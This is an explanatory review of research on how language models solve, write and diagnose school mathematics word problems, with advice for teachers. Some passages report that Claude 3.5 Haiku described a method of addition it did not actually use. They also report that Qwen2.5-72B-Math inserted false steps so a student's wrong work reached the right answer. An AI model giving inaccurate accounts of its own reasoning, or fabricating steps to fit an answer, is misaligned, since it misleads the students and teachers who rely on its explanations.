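The closest thing to a contextual word problem in the 2026 tests is a question that spread on social media early in the year. Someone wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Is it better to walk or to drive? The owner has to drive, because the car needs to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the person who posted the question got the wrong answer, to walk, from Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. Gemini and DeepSeek gave the same answer in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026).

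*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examines why by testing seven open models on six wordings of the question, along with two similar scenarios. Six of the models preferred walking to the car wash in every wording, and they got only 9 of 108 prompts right across all three scenarios. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

The researchers then changed the distance and compared the answers with those to an ordinary question about going to a coffee shop. In both cases the models shifted from walking to driving as the distance grew, along a curve of the same shape. Having to wash a car moved the curve somewhat towards driving, but the distance still decided the answer when it should have been irrelevant, much as a student might see "more" and add.

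### Do models "make sense" of word problems?

Strohmaier and colleagues argue in the title of their paper that language models "don't make sense of word problems". This could be a claim about behaviour, that models often answer as though the real situation did not matter, or a claim about mechanism, that they never build a situation model, even when their answers are right. A language model could behave perfectly without a situation model, or have one and fail to use it.

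The 2025 models did not reliably take the situation into account, but it is too strong to say that they ignore it, because o3 took it into account in 85% of its answers to contextual problems.

The claim about mechanism rests on how models produce text. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model handles a word problem as it handles any other text, by predicting one token after another.
2. Reasoning steps are more text that the model produces in the same way, so they don't add a picture of the situation.
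3. What a model can state about the world comes from patterns in text. A child learns that you can't divide a balloon by seeing one pop, whereas a model has only the sentences in which "balloon" and "divide" occur together.
4. So the model goes directly from the problem to the solution, which is direct translation.

The models' weaker results on problematic problems fit this argument. Strohmaier and colleagues add that training encourages the pattern, because most collections of word problems contain standard problems with a single numerical answer. Even the flawed problems in these collections have an answer key, so a model that declined to answer a nonsensical problem in SVAMP would lose a mark.

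One reply to this argument is that models have improved. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5 both predict tokens, but the share of acceptable answers to the classic problems rose from 51% with the former to 80% with the latter. This would be hard to explain if predicting tokens made it impossible to take a situation into account. Strohmaier and colleagues could respond that newer models have simply learned more patterns, and they point out that GPT-5 brought no substantial improvement over o3. Still, the improvement shows that models that predict tokens can do much better than the early ones did.

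Another reply is that the study has no student comparison group. The researchers acknowledge this and think models probably outperform students on the problematic problems too. Only 17% of the Flemish pupils' reactions were realistic, even though pupils, unlike the models, got credit for adding a sensible remark to a routine answer. Yet few researchers conclude that children cannot picture a plank, since many pupils seemed to have the knowledge but not use it. A model's unrealistic answers are equally weak evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

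The prompt also matters. The words "mathematical word problem" would cue a student to follow classroom conventions, and they may have had a similar effect on the models, whose one-line prompt contained them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that instructions describing when to decline increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a short structured prompt led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials. With the same prompt placed inside the long instructions of a commercial product, the model was right between 0% and 30% of the time. So the minimal prompt underestimates what models can do, but it is a reasonable test of what most students will get.

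Finally, all five models came from OpenAI. Arena's results on nonsense questions suggest that models from another company might have behaved quite differently, at least in 2026.

### Looking inside the model

These replies mostly concern behaviour. To test the claim about mechanism, researchers have to look at what happens inside a model before it writes an answer. Strohmaier and colleagues write that in basic text generation "there is no hidden layer to analyze", because the output is the process. This is true of the text a user sees, but between reading a problem and choosing a token, a model performs calculations in many layers, and researchers can examine the intermediate results.

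Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch on computer-generated grade-school problems, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. The model solved 99% of test problems that were similar in length to the training problems but had different solution patterns. It also did well on problems that needed more steps than any in its training, which means it could not just be repeating memorised solutions.

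The model almost always produced the shortest solution. Suppose a problem gives X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution calculates X and then Y, and leaves out E. To write such a solution, the model needs some way of determining in advance which quantities the answer depends on.

The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a particular fact from a model's internal calculations. By the end of the question, before the model had written any of its solution, the probes identified which quantities it would need with about 90% accuracy or better. They also identified which quantities depended on which others, including ones that had no bearing on the question. The same probes did much worse on an untrained model, so the information came from what the model had learned. When the model did calculate an unnecessary quantity, the probes had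 often already marked it as needed, which means that some mistakes begin in something like a plan, before the model starts writing.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models represent numbers internally in geometric patterns such as lines, circles and spirals. Liu and colleagues trained probes to detect, as a model reasoned, whether a problem was answerable. By the end, most of the probes were right more than 80% of the time, even though the models often gave a definite answer to unanswerable problems. When the researchers interrupted a model that was going to fail and asked it why the problem had no answer, it could often give the correct reason.

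These findings count against the strong claim that a model passes from text to answer with nothing in between, but they don't show that a model pictures the situation. Ye and colleagues deliberately removed common sense from their problems, so the model never needed to know, for example, that a burning candle gets shorter. They also used small whole-number arithmetic and artificial sentences, and they decline to extend the findings to models as large as GPT-4. Their probes found something closer to a mathematical model, a set of relations between quantities, than to a situation model. The rope problem depends on the unstated fact that knots use up rope. Whether current models represent such facts while they solve a problem is still an open question.

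### When the stated method is not the method used

Asking students how they solved the problem is a fairly good way for a teacher to settle the matter. Boris, for example, explained that his half bus was a twenty-first bus, half full. Asking a language model works less well, and an experiment on simple addition shows why.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one process estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, from the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model had learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had learned to add in some other way during training.

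The explanation gave a correct way to add 36 and 59, and a pupil could learn from it, but it didn't describe what the model had done. A model's explanation of a word problem may differ from how it solved it in the same way. It could write "imagine the man tying the pieces together" without having represented the knots when it worked out its answer, or explain its answer clumsily despite having a useful representation. Gu and colleagues also found that a model can write in its reasoning that information is missing and then give a final answer that ignores this.

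### What each claim would mean for teaching

If the claim about behaviour is true, a chatbot could approve a student's unrealistic answer or mark a realistic one wrong, as Strohmaier and colleagues warn. It might tell a student who writes "at least 9 pieces, because of the knots" that the answer is 8. The risk is greatest when routine arithmetic gives a neat whole number, because nothing in the result alerts the student or the model to a mistake. Teachers should therefore work out the answers to problematic problems themselves before they let students discuss them with a chatbot. Telling the model to check whether the problem makes sense and to state its assumptions also helps, though the car wash results show that such instructions can lose their effect inside a longer prompt.

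This claim could also go out of date with the next model, and a teacher can test it in a few minutes. A new problem is a better test than the captain or the planks, because a model may have seen those with their answers. For example, a teacher could ask how many 30 cm strips of paper a class needs to glue together to make a banner 3 metres long. Division gives 10, but the strips have to overlap where they are glued, so the class needs at least 11. If a model answers 10 several times in a row, it isn't ready to judge students' answers to problems like this one.

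If the claim about mechanism is true, Strohmaier and colleagues think it limits a model's value as a tutor, because the model's process doesn't match the one students need to learn. But a textbook has no situation model either, and its worked examples still help students, who picture the situation themselves. Students need the explanation on the screen to go through the situation, for instance by describing the knots before dividing. The mechanism matters more when a teacher wants to predict how a model will handle an unfamiliar problem. If success depends on similarity to training text, good results on well-known problems are weak evidence of how the model will do on new ones. Students who ask the model how it found a solution may get a method worth learning, but they should not take it as an example of how a good solver thinks.

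Even if models do represent the situations in word problems, teachers can't count on them to point out a problem that makes no sense. The models Liu and colleagues studied contained signs that a problem was unanswerable, but answered it anyway. Many pupils similarly calculate a captain's age from a number of sheep, even though they know the two are unrelated.

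## Can teachers use a model to write word problems and foresee mistakes?

Current language models can write a solvable standard problem in seconds, but a teacher still has to check that the story makes sense and suits the class. Models are less useful for predicting students' mistakes, mainly because they don't imitate less knowledgeable people well.

### What teachers ask for

In *AI Gets Math Wrong Sometimes. How Teachers Deal With Its Shortcomings*, Schwartz (2024) interviewed two American teachers who already used ChatGPT to plan lessons. Lane Walker asked it for two-step algebra problems and checked every one because she had found errors before. David Dai asked it for ideas. For a unit on polygons and angles, it suggested cathedrals' stained-glass windows, which he used to introduce the lesson. Other teachers want a model to simplify a difficult text or to predict students' mistakes.

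Teachers can also ask a model to rewrite a textbook problem around students' interests, which researchers call context personalisation. For *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded seven American seventh-grade teachers doing this with GPT-4o. The teachers wrote 143 problems, and each problem took about four minutes and four prompts. Their follow-up prompts most often named a specific reference, such as the video game Mario Kart, but many corrected the story or the numbers. One teacher pointed out that you can't have half a coin. Another objected to a problem about buying curtain rods, which few 12-year-olds do, and the model switched to posters.

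One alternative version of a ten-problem assignment takes 40 minutes at four minutes a problem. The researchers had hoped for four versions of each problem but soon realized this would take too long. Students rated the problems only about 2.5 out of 5, both for how interesting they were and for how well they matched the students' interests.

### A generator with four checkers

In another study, Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation*, gave some of the checking to software. The teacher enters a textbook problem and a topic, such as baseball, and GPT-4o drafts a new version. Four "agents", each with its own instructions, then check the draft:

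- The authenticity agent checks whether students of this age would relate to the context.
- The realism agent checks whether the quantities, units and details are plausible.
- The reading-level agent checks the vocabulary and sentences.
- The hallucination agent checks whether the mathematics still matches the original problem.

A fifth agent revises any draft that fails a check, for up to five rounds. The teacher can then ask for more changes before assigning the problem.

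Eight seventh-grade teachers made 212 problems this way and accepted 166 of them unchanged. They sent 179 requests about the other 46. Most often, in 48 requests, they adjusted the topic, for example from pop to hip-hop. In another 25, they asked for clearer mathematics or a different term. In one case, the system had turned a problem about circles into a general proportion problem without circles, and the teacher asked for the problem to include circles again.

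In ten requests, teachers pointed out that a problem was unrealistic. One teacher asked whether the game Roblox has fractional blocks, and another objected that nobody eats 7.5 boxes of macaroni cheese. Students caught a few faults that the agents and teachers had missed, including a chef who made eight sushi rolls a minute. The arithmetic in such problems can be correct even though the quantity makes no sense in the story. The agents caught many realism faults before the teachers saw the drafts, but the study had no comparison group without agents, so it can't show how many faults they prevented.

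Most students who commented on the topic were unhappy with it. Of 422 sets of comments, 160 described a topic the student disliked or had no connection with, and 83 described one the student liked. One student was listening to Taylor Swift when a problem about her came up and thought it was perfect, while another couldn't stand her music. A teacher who chooses one topic for a whole class can't avoid giving some students a topic they dislike.

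### Do personalised problems improve learning?

Research on personalisation in general has had encouraging but mixed results. Walkington, Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Lin and colleagues, which found that personalisation improves both interest and learning. The estimated gain in interest was 0.89 SD when problems closely matched students' particular interests. However, Walkington and colleagues also cite a study in which superficial personalisation raised interest without improving learning, and another that found no effect.

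There is less evidence for problems that a language model has personalised. Christ, Molitz and colleagues (2025), in *EDUMATH*, gave 82 fourth-graders one model-written and one human-written problem a week for four weeks. Another 12 children in grades 3 to 5 got problems about their own interests. The children did about equally well on both kinds but preferred the model's, including all but one in the smaller group. The human-written problems were not about the children's interests, so the children may have preferred the topics rather than the writing.

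A 2025 study by Taşdelen and Bodemer found that elementary students were more motivated and performed better when a model had personalised their problems. To show that students also learned more, a study would need to find better scores on a later unassisted test with ordinary problems. No published study seems to have done this for word problems personalised by a language model.

### What goes wrong in generated problems

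The most detailed count of faults comes from models that are now history. Ariyarathne, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models*, asked Llama-2 for problems on a given topic for a given grade, from 1 to 6. Reviewers then looked for 12 types of fault. These five matter most for teachers:

| Fault | Example | Share of Llama-2's problems |
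|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | Tommy has 5 apples and a friend gives him more. How many has he now? | 7% |
| Unrealistic | Amy has 8 candies and eats 10. How many are left? | 5% |
| Wrong units | John travels 20 miles by bicycle and 2 kilograms on foot. | Under 1% |
| Wrong grade | A first-grade problem adds $12.50 and $8.75. | 47% |
| Wrong topic | A request for addition produces a subtraction problem. | 57% |

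Llama-2 usually wrote sensible problems, but about half the time they did not match what the researchers had requested. The researchers then trained the model on some 4,000 problems labelled by grade and topic and put five examples in each prompt. The share with the wrong grade fell to 20% and the share with the wrong topic to 19%, but the share of unsolvable problems rose to 18%.

Later models did much better. Christ and colleagues tested several on problems for grades 3 to 5. To pass, a problem had to be solvable and suitable for school, match a specific curriculum standard and come with an accurate, readable solution. GPT-4o passed 92.8% of the time, but Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed only 63.9%. Each prompt included eight good examples, so a teacher who types a one-line request may get worse results.

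Even sound problems can lack variety. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared 1,477 practice problems from an American curriculum with problems that six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote for the same units, after removing any that were unclear, unsolvable or off topic. About 49% of the curriculum's problems asked students to compute something, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Fewer than 1% of the models' problems asked students to analyse someone's reasoning, and fewer than 1% asked them to connect two representations, such as an equation and a graph. Asking for 20 varied problems at once reduced the share of computation problems to 64%, but much of the added variety was in the words and numbers. The prompts never named a type of task, though, so a teacher who asks for "a wrong solution for students to correct" may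 well get one.

### Can a model catch the faults?

Models can catch some faults, but they often miss the ones that require solving the problem or knowing the curriculum. Ariyarathne and colleagues had Google's Gemini check whether each generated problem was solvable. In a sample of 200 that people had also checked, it caught 40% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly rejected 12% of the solvable ones. This fits models' tendency to answer senseless problems as if nothing were wrong. Ariyarathne and colleagues also had models check for all 12 faults. The models were reliable on incomplete sentences and unsafe topics but agreed much less with people about solvability and grade level.

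In *Automatically Identifying Errors in Primary Level Math Word Problems*, Mai (2025) tested small open models as checkers on 5,098 generated problems, and the best reached 90% accuracy. This is probably less impressive than it sounds, because most problems are free of most faults. On Llama-2's problems, a checker that never reported a fault would have been right about 90% of the time, averaged over the 12 types of fault.

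People also disagree about which problems are good enough. Christ and colleagues used a model to judge most of their problems and compared its judgments with those of two human reviewers on a sample of 100. The model agreed with the reviewers 75% of the time, about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other (76%). The pass rates above are therefore approximate.

### Simpler wording

Rewording a word problem can remove difficulties unrelated to mathematics, but a model may add hints that give away reasoning the student should do. In *Using ChatGPT 3.5 to Reformulate Word Problems for State Exam in Mathematics*, Luik, Keivabu and Orav-Puurand gave 26 Estonian students aged 17 and 18 four exam problems. A week later, the students solved versions reworded by ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. Their average score rose from 9.2 to 11.8 out of 35.

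The simpler wording probably didn't cause this rise. ChatGPT reworded only the first two problems, and scores on those barely changed. Only the fourth problem had a statistically significant gain, and there ChatGPT kept the original text and added hints, including the formula. All the students had solved the original version first, so practice may have helped.

The new texts were about twice as long, and up to 8 of the 26 students found the hints in any one problem confusing. According to one hint, "3 less" requires subtraction and "2 more" means addition. A student who followed that advice on the problem about Anna's 12 stickers would add 4 and get 16. It is better to ask the model to shorten the sentences and explain unusual words, without adding hints or changing the numbers or the question. The teacher should then compare the two versions line by line, because a rewrite can easily change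 the meaning of a phrase such as "4 more than".

### From a request to a usable problem

Suppose a teacher asks a model to write a division problem for ten-year-olds about a school sports day. The model writes, "Ninety children sign up for sports day. The school puts them in teams of 12. How many teams are there?" It gives the answer as 90 ÷ 12 = 7.5.

The teacher solves the problem before reading the model's answer and asks whether the result could exist. Half a team can't, and there are at least three ways to repair the problem:

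1. **Change the number.** With 96 children there are 8 teams, and 8 × 12 = 96. This is now a standard problem, suitable for practising division.
2. **Change what students divide.** If the school cuts 90 metres of rope into 12 equal pieces, each piece is 7.5 metres long. The problem now practises decimals.
3. **Keep the numbers and change the question.** "How would you arrange the teams, and why?" Seven full teams leave 6 children over. The school could have six teams of 13 and one of 12, or it could find 6 more children and make 8 teams.

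The third version is a problematic problem, and it's the only one of the three that makes students return to the story after dividing. A generator that removes every awkward quantity would produce worksheets in which each division comes out evenly, and students would learn that they never need to check their answers against the story.

The teacher also needs a solution to show the class. Přibyl and Tichá (2026), in *Using a large language model to analyse problem solving*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24 lower-secondary tasks in Czech. The model often gave correct answers without checking them. When the prompt set out the phases of problem solving, every solution included a check. A teacher can therefore ask the model to end its solution by checking the answer against the story.

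### Making a standard problem problematic on purpose

A teacher can turn a standard problem into a problematic one with a small change to the situation:

| Standard problem | Change | Problematic version | Routine answer | Realistic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A choir has 15 girls and 8 boys. How many children sing in it? | Let the groups overlap | The choir has 15 children and the chess club has 8. How many children belong to at least one? | 23 | Between 15 and 23 |
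| A sunflower is 10 cm tall and grows 5 cm a week. How tall is it after 4 weeks? | Go beyond the point where the pattern holds | How tall is it after 2 years? | 530 cm | It will have died |
| Sam buys 3 notebooks at £2 each and 2 pens at £1 each. What does he pay? | Remove a fact | Sam buys 3 notebooks at £2 each and 2 pens. What does he pay? | £8 | More than £6, depending on the pens |

A model can suggest twenty stories in which two groups might overlap, and the teacher can pick one that the class will recognise. The teacher should write the answer key, because the model may give the routine answer of adding the two groups.

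### Predicting students' mistakes

Models can suggest plausible mistakes on routine problems. Přibyl and Tichá also had Gemini simulate three kinds of student solving the Czech tasks. On routine tasks the simulated students made believable errors and left out steps, but on non-routine tasks they were often unrealistically advanced.

The same problem appears in conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated children. The researchers chose conversations where the simulated child stepped outside its assigned profile at least once, so the study can't show how often this happens overall. In a third-grade subtraction lesson, 67% of these lapses involved knowledge or methods the child wasn't supposed to have. When the researchers put the same teacher questions to GPT-5.3 again, it lapsed 62%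 of the time if it saw only the question, and 70% to 90% of the time if it also saw the earlier conversation. Stronger models generally did better, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help.

Teachers also can't rely on a model to estimate how hard a problem will be for a class. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that strong models outperformed the average student in every grade. Telling a model to answer at a particular grade level changed its results, but no combination of model and prompt matched average students across grades and subjects.

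It therefore seems better for a teacher to ask the model once for a list of likely wrong answers, with the steps behind each, than to role-play a long lesson with it. The teacher can compare the list with mistakes in old test papers, since a plausible mistake may still be rare. For a problematic problem, the most likely mistake is usually the routine answer, such as 7.5 teams on the sports day problem, and the teacher can find it without a model by doing the obvious calculation.

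## Can a model find a student's mistake and help without giving the answer?

Language models can usually tell that an answer is wrong, but they are much less reliable at finding where the student first went wrong and why. They can offer hints without giving the answer, but students often ignore the hints. Two Cambridge studies reported in December 2026 found that human tutors still teach mathematics better in important respects.

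Suppose a problem reads, "Anna has 12 stickers, which is 4 more than Ben has. They put their stickers together and share them equally among 4 friends. How many does each friend get?" A boy called Leo writes:

1. Ben has 12 + 4 = 16 stickers.
2. Together they have 12 + 16 = 28.
3. 28 ÷ 4 = 7, so each friend gets 7.

The right answer is 5, because Ben has 8 stickers and the two children have 20 between them. A tutor who wants to help Leo has to make five moves:

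- Judge the work. The answer 7 is wrong.
- Locate the first error. It is in line 1. Lines 2 and 3 follow correctly from it, so Leo needs no help with adding or dividing.
- Infer the misconception. Leo may treat "more" as a signal to add, or he may think the sentence says that Ben has 4 more than Anna.
- Choose a hint. "Who has more stickers, Anna or Ben?" leaves the work to Leo and also tests the two explanations. If he says Anna, he understood the sentence and followed the keyword anyway. If he says Ben, he misread it.
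- Decide when to stop. Once Leo has corrected line 1, he can probably redo the other lines alone.

### Finding the first error

A model can easily check a student's answer by solving the problem and comparing, but finding the mistake is harder. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school word problems and asked which step contained the first mistake. A random guess would be right 18% of the time. GPT-4o was right 54% of the time, and LearnLM-1.5-Pro, a Google model built for teaching, 55%. When the researchers also supplied a correct solution, both models' accuracy rose only to 64%.

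A correct solution is of limited help in finding a student's mistake because it may use a different method. For Leo's problem, the answer key might say 12 × 2 − 4 = 20, then 20 ÷ 4 = 5. It doesn't include the 8 that Leo should have found, so the model has nothing to compare with his 16. The researchers therefore had each model first rewrite the student's solution, keeping the method and changing only what was wrong. Leo's lines would become 12 − 4 = 8, 12 + 8 = 20 and 20 ÷ 4 = 5, and the first line that differs from his is the first error. This step raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B, an open model, from 50% to 61%, but raised GPT-4o's by only one percentage point.

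Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned to solve mathematics problems, got worse at finding the first error with help. It succeeded 45% of the time on its own, 30% with the correct solution, and 19%, about chance, after rewriting the student's work. Its rewrites often kept the student's mistake and added false statements further down so that the final number came out right. In Leo's case, that would mean keeping Ben's 16 stickers and then writing that 12 + 16 = 20.

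The type of mistake also mattered. When a student had misunderstood the question, as Leo did, the models tended to place the error well after the step where it happened. A tutor that places Leo's mistake at 28 ÷ 4 will give him a lesson on division that he doesn't need.

These figures have two weaknesses. The wrong solutions came from MathDial, a collection in which language models played the students, so children's mistakes may be easier or harder to locate. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

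### Right answers that hide wrong reasoning

If Leo adds whenever he sees "more", he will correctly work out how many stickers Anna has when Ben has 8 and she has 4 more. A tutor that checks only the answer will praise him for the habit that caused his earlier mistake.

*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) examines correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, using 20,964 real student responses from Eedi, a British mathematics platform. Each response included a short written explanation, and expert raters had marked whether the reasoning was sound. One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and making the result negative "since there are negatives", which gave the correct answer, −3. The same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

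Only 343 responses, fewer than 2%, combined a right answer with a visible misconception. The researchers tested several models on 61 of them. T5, a small model they had trained on the Eedi data, recognised nearly every wrong answer but caught only 57% of the misconceptions behind right ones. It seems to have learned to treat a correct answer as a sign of correct reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger commercial model, caught 84%, though with only 61 cases the true figure could plausibly lie between 72% and 91%. Giving Gemini more time to reason didn't help.

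Better detection comes with false alarms. Even Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged about four students with sound reasoning for every misconception it caught. In a follow-up reported in *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) tested Gemma 4 26B, an open model that can run on ordinary hardware, and the ratio was about eight to one. The ratio is high because few right answers hide a misconception. Of every 1,000 responses, about 16 were right answers that hid one, and Gemma caught 84% of those, or about 13. About 600 were right for good reasons, and Gemma flagged 18% of those, or 108.

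The follow-up tried two remedies. The first gave the model a mark scheme describing the expected reasoning, which left detection unchanged but cut the share of students with sound reasoning whom Gemma wrongly flagged from 25% to 18%. The second let the model answer "needs clarification" instead of forcing a verdict, because the explanations averaged 16 words and many were too short for anyone to judge. A tutor can then ask such a student how they got the answer. A false alarm sent to a teacher takes up the teacher's time, but in a chat the student only has to answer one extra question, and explaining one's reasoning is good practice anyway. No students have yet answered the model's follow-up questions, so the idea remains untested in class.

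Teachers can avoid much of the problem by choosing numbers carefully. Two of the 15 questions in the Eedi data accounted for 71% of the hidden misconceptions, because a common wrong method gave the right answer to both. Similar questions did not hide misconceptions unusually often. A teacher who suspects that Leo adds whenever he sees "more" should therefore set the version in which Anna has 12 stickers, "which is 4 more than Ben has", because adding gives the wrong answer there.

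### Naming the misconception

A misconception is a consistent wrong idea, as opposed to a slip. Knowing that Leo's first line is wrong doesn't tell a tutor which idea produced it. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gave five small open models 220 examples of students' errors and asked them to pick the underlying misconception from a list of 55. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was right 55% of the time, far above chance. Mistral-7B was right 8% of the time when simply asked, and at most 26% with added support. Yet Mistral scored highest of the five on a separate test of whether a response contained a mistake at all, so detecting a mistake and identifying the misconception behind it seem to be different skills.

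The models were also more likely to mark responses wrong when they saw more of the preceding dialogue. The share of responses they labelled incorrect rose from 56% to 80%, and the share of correct responses they recognised fell from 44% to 20%. A tutor with this bias could tell Leo that he is still wrong after he has fixed line 1. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that OpenAI models refused to accept a student's correct answer in a few chats.

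Lee and colleagues tested whether models tutor better when they are told a simulated student's misconception. In one condition, the researchers deliberately gave the models the wrong misconception, which would be unfair to try on real children. After the tutoring, the simulated student attempted a new problem.

| What the researchers told the tutor | Simulated students who then solved a new problem |
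|---|---|
| The true misconception | 76.6% |
| Nothing | 78.5% |
| A false misconception of the same general type | 80.8% |

The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. In Leo's case, it would make no difference whether the tutor was told that he follows keywords or that he misreads comparisons. Perhaps small models don't use the diagnosis, or perhaps the simulated students, also played by a language model, recover after almost any reasonable explanation. The students don't seem to have been too easy to teach, since they solved the new problem only 7% of the time without tutoring. But a real child may give up a false idea less readily than a program told to act it out, so the experiment doesn't show that diagnosis is unimportant in a classroom.

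### Why good solvers can be poor diagnosticians

A model can solve Leo's problem with whichever valid method is most familiar, but to diagnose his work it has to follow steps it would never choose. It must carry the incorrect 16 forward to see that line 2 follows correctly from it, then infer the idea behind the mistake, which Leo never wrote down. There are many wrong ways to reach 7, and several different ideas can lead to the same wrong line.

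Srivatsa and colleagues found that a model's ability to solve a problem had almost no bearing on whether it could find a student's error in it. How closely the correct solution matched the student's steps mattered far more. Qwen2.5-72B-Math failed to correct a step in a student's work that it could solve itself. Training that rewards only the right final answer may widen this gap between solving and correcting, because the model may steer a student's solution towards that answer, as Qwen did.

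It is unclear how much newer models have improved at finding students' mistakes. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 found the earliest mistake only about half the time. That is no better than GPT-4o's 54%, though the two tests used different solutions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Scores on the correct answer trap improved more, from 57% to 84%, but this compares a small specialised model with a large general one, and newer models still report many mistakes that aren't there. Nobody seems to have repeated the error-location test on the strongest models of late 2026, which solve far harder mathematics than GPT-5 did. They may well do better, but so far progress at solving problems has been a poor guide to progress at diagnosing mistakes.

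### Choosing a hint

There is broad agreement on what makes a good reply to a mistake. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes a good reply as one that is accurate, avoids revealing the answer too early and guides the student to correct the mistake. "Ben has 8 stickers, so try again" is accurate but does the hardest step for Leo. "Read the question again" reveals nothing but gives him nothing to work with. Asking who has more stickers gives him a hint without doing that step for him.

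Models can withhold answers when instructed to. In the dialogues that Lee and colleagues generated, the tutors revealed the answer only about 7% of the time. Writing useful feedback on a whole solution is harder. Hsu, Tang and Yen (2026) built the MathEDU dataset from students' real written solutions and their teachers' comments on them. A model they trained on it was good at judging whether a solution was correct but struggled to write detailed feedback like a teacher's.

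Human experts nevertheless find much of what models write acceptable. In a 2025 study with 165 British students aged 13 to 15, tutors supervised LearnLM as it chatted with students about mathematics. They approved 76.4% of its messages with little or no editing, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. Eedi, which ran the study with Google DeepMind, reports that 44.3% of the edits managed the pace of the conversation, for example when repeated guiding questions were frustrating a student, and 19.5% softened the tone.

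### Benchmarks and real chats

Computer scientists usually rate AI tutors with benchmarks, which score a model's replies in sample tutoring conversations. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that four widely used sets of criteria reward much the same behaviour: withholding the answer, addressing the student's particular mistake, asking guiding questions, giving small hints and staying on topic. These criteria assume that students answer the tutor's questions, and the researchers checked whether real students do.

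One study compared more than 9,000 chats from nine collections, four of them benchmarks and five from chatbots that students actually used. A language model scored each chat for how much guidance the tutor offered and how far the student went along with it, on a scale from −1 (the student sets the direction) to +1 (the student follows the tutor). Two people reviewed a sample and agreed with 79% of the scores for how far the student went along.

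| Where the chats came from | Average score for following the tutor |
|---|---|
| Four benchmarks | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Khan Academy's tutor, school mathematics | 0.68 |
| Two university chatbots told to guide students | 0.30 and 0.36 |
| Two university chatbots without such instructions | About 0 |

University students often skipped the tutor's guiding question and asked for what they wanted. In one chat, the tutor kept offering hints until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it. Offering more guidance was only weakly associated with students following it. Neagu and colleagues suggest that ignoring a chatbot has no social consequences for a student, whereas ignoring a person feels rude. In the benchmark that recorded real pupils with human tutors, pupils mostly followed the guidance, with an average score of 0.76.

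A tutor that skips a guiding question isn't always teaching badly, though. If Leo has already realised that Ben has 8 stickers and types "so is it 5?", a tutor that asks him again who has more wastes his time. A benchmark that rewards guiding questions could still score that question highly. A student who has been stuck for an hour may also need a direct explanation more than another hint.

The criticism applies less clearly to schoolchildren. Khan Academy's was the only real chatbot in the comparison that served pupils below university level, and its users followed the tutor about as much as the benchmarks assume. But its chats were selected as examples of good use, so they probably make both the tutor and the students look better than usual. The researchers also measured only what happened in the chats, not what students learned, so they can't say whether students who didn't follow the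 tutor did worse.

### How the scoring changes the result

Another way to rate a tutor is to see whether the student can solve a new problem afterwards, but the result depends heavily on how researchers mark the student's reply. Lee and colleagues scored the same 2,250 conversations in three ways. Requiring an exact match with the expected answer gave a success rate of 42.1%. A rule that looked for the right number, with some tolerance, gave 45.8%. A language model acting as judge, which accepted paraphrases and gave credit for sound reasoning, gave 81.3%.

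Some of the difference is trivial. An exact match would fail Leo for writing "they get five each" where the marking program expected "5". But about three quarters of the replies that failed the exact match and passed the judge didn't contain the expected number in any form the second method could detect. The judge passed them because the explanation showed understanding. Whether that was right depends on the purpose of the test. A teacher who wants to know if Leo now understands comparisons might pass a good explanation with a slip at the end, but it would get few marks in an exam.

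Human readers agreed with the judge. On 100 of the clearest conversations, three people decided by majority vote that 88% of the students had succeeded. Four language models acting as judges came within three points of that figure, while exact matching gave 52%. But these students were simulated and wrote tidy explanations, so the models may not agree as well with people about a child who writes "i did it in my head".

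The marking method also changed which tutor scored highest. Qwen-2.5-7B led under exact matching, Qwen3.5-9B led with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and Phi-4 led with Claude or Gemini as the judge. These three were always within three points of one another, so any ranking among them is mostly noise. The teaching strategy also made little difference. Under the language-model judge, direct explanation, analogies, counterexamples and guiding questions all scored within about seven points of one another. A school that compares two products by their published success rates therefore needs to know whether the companies marked the answers the same way.

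### Compared with human tutors

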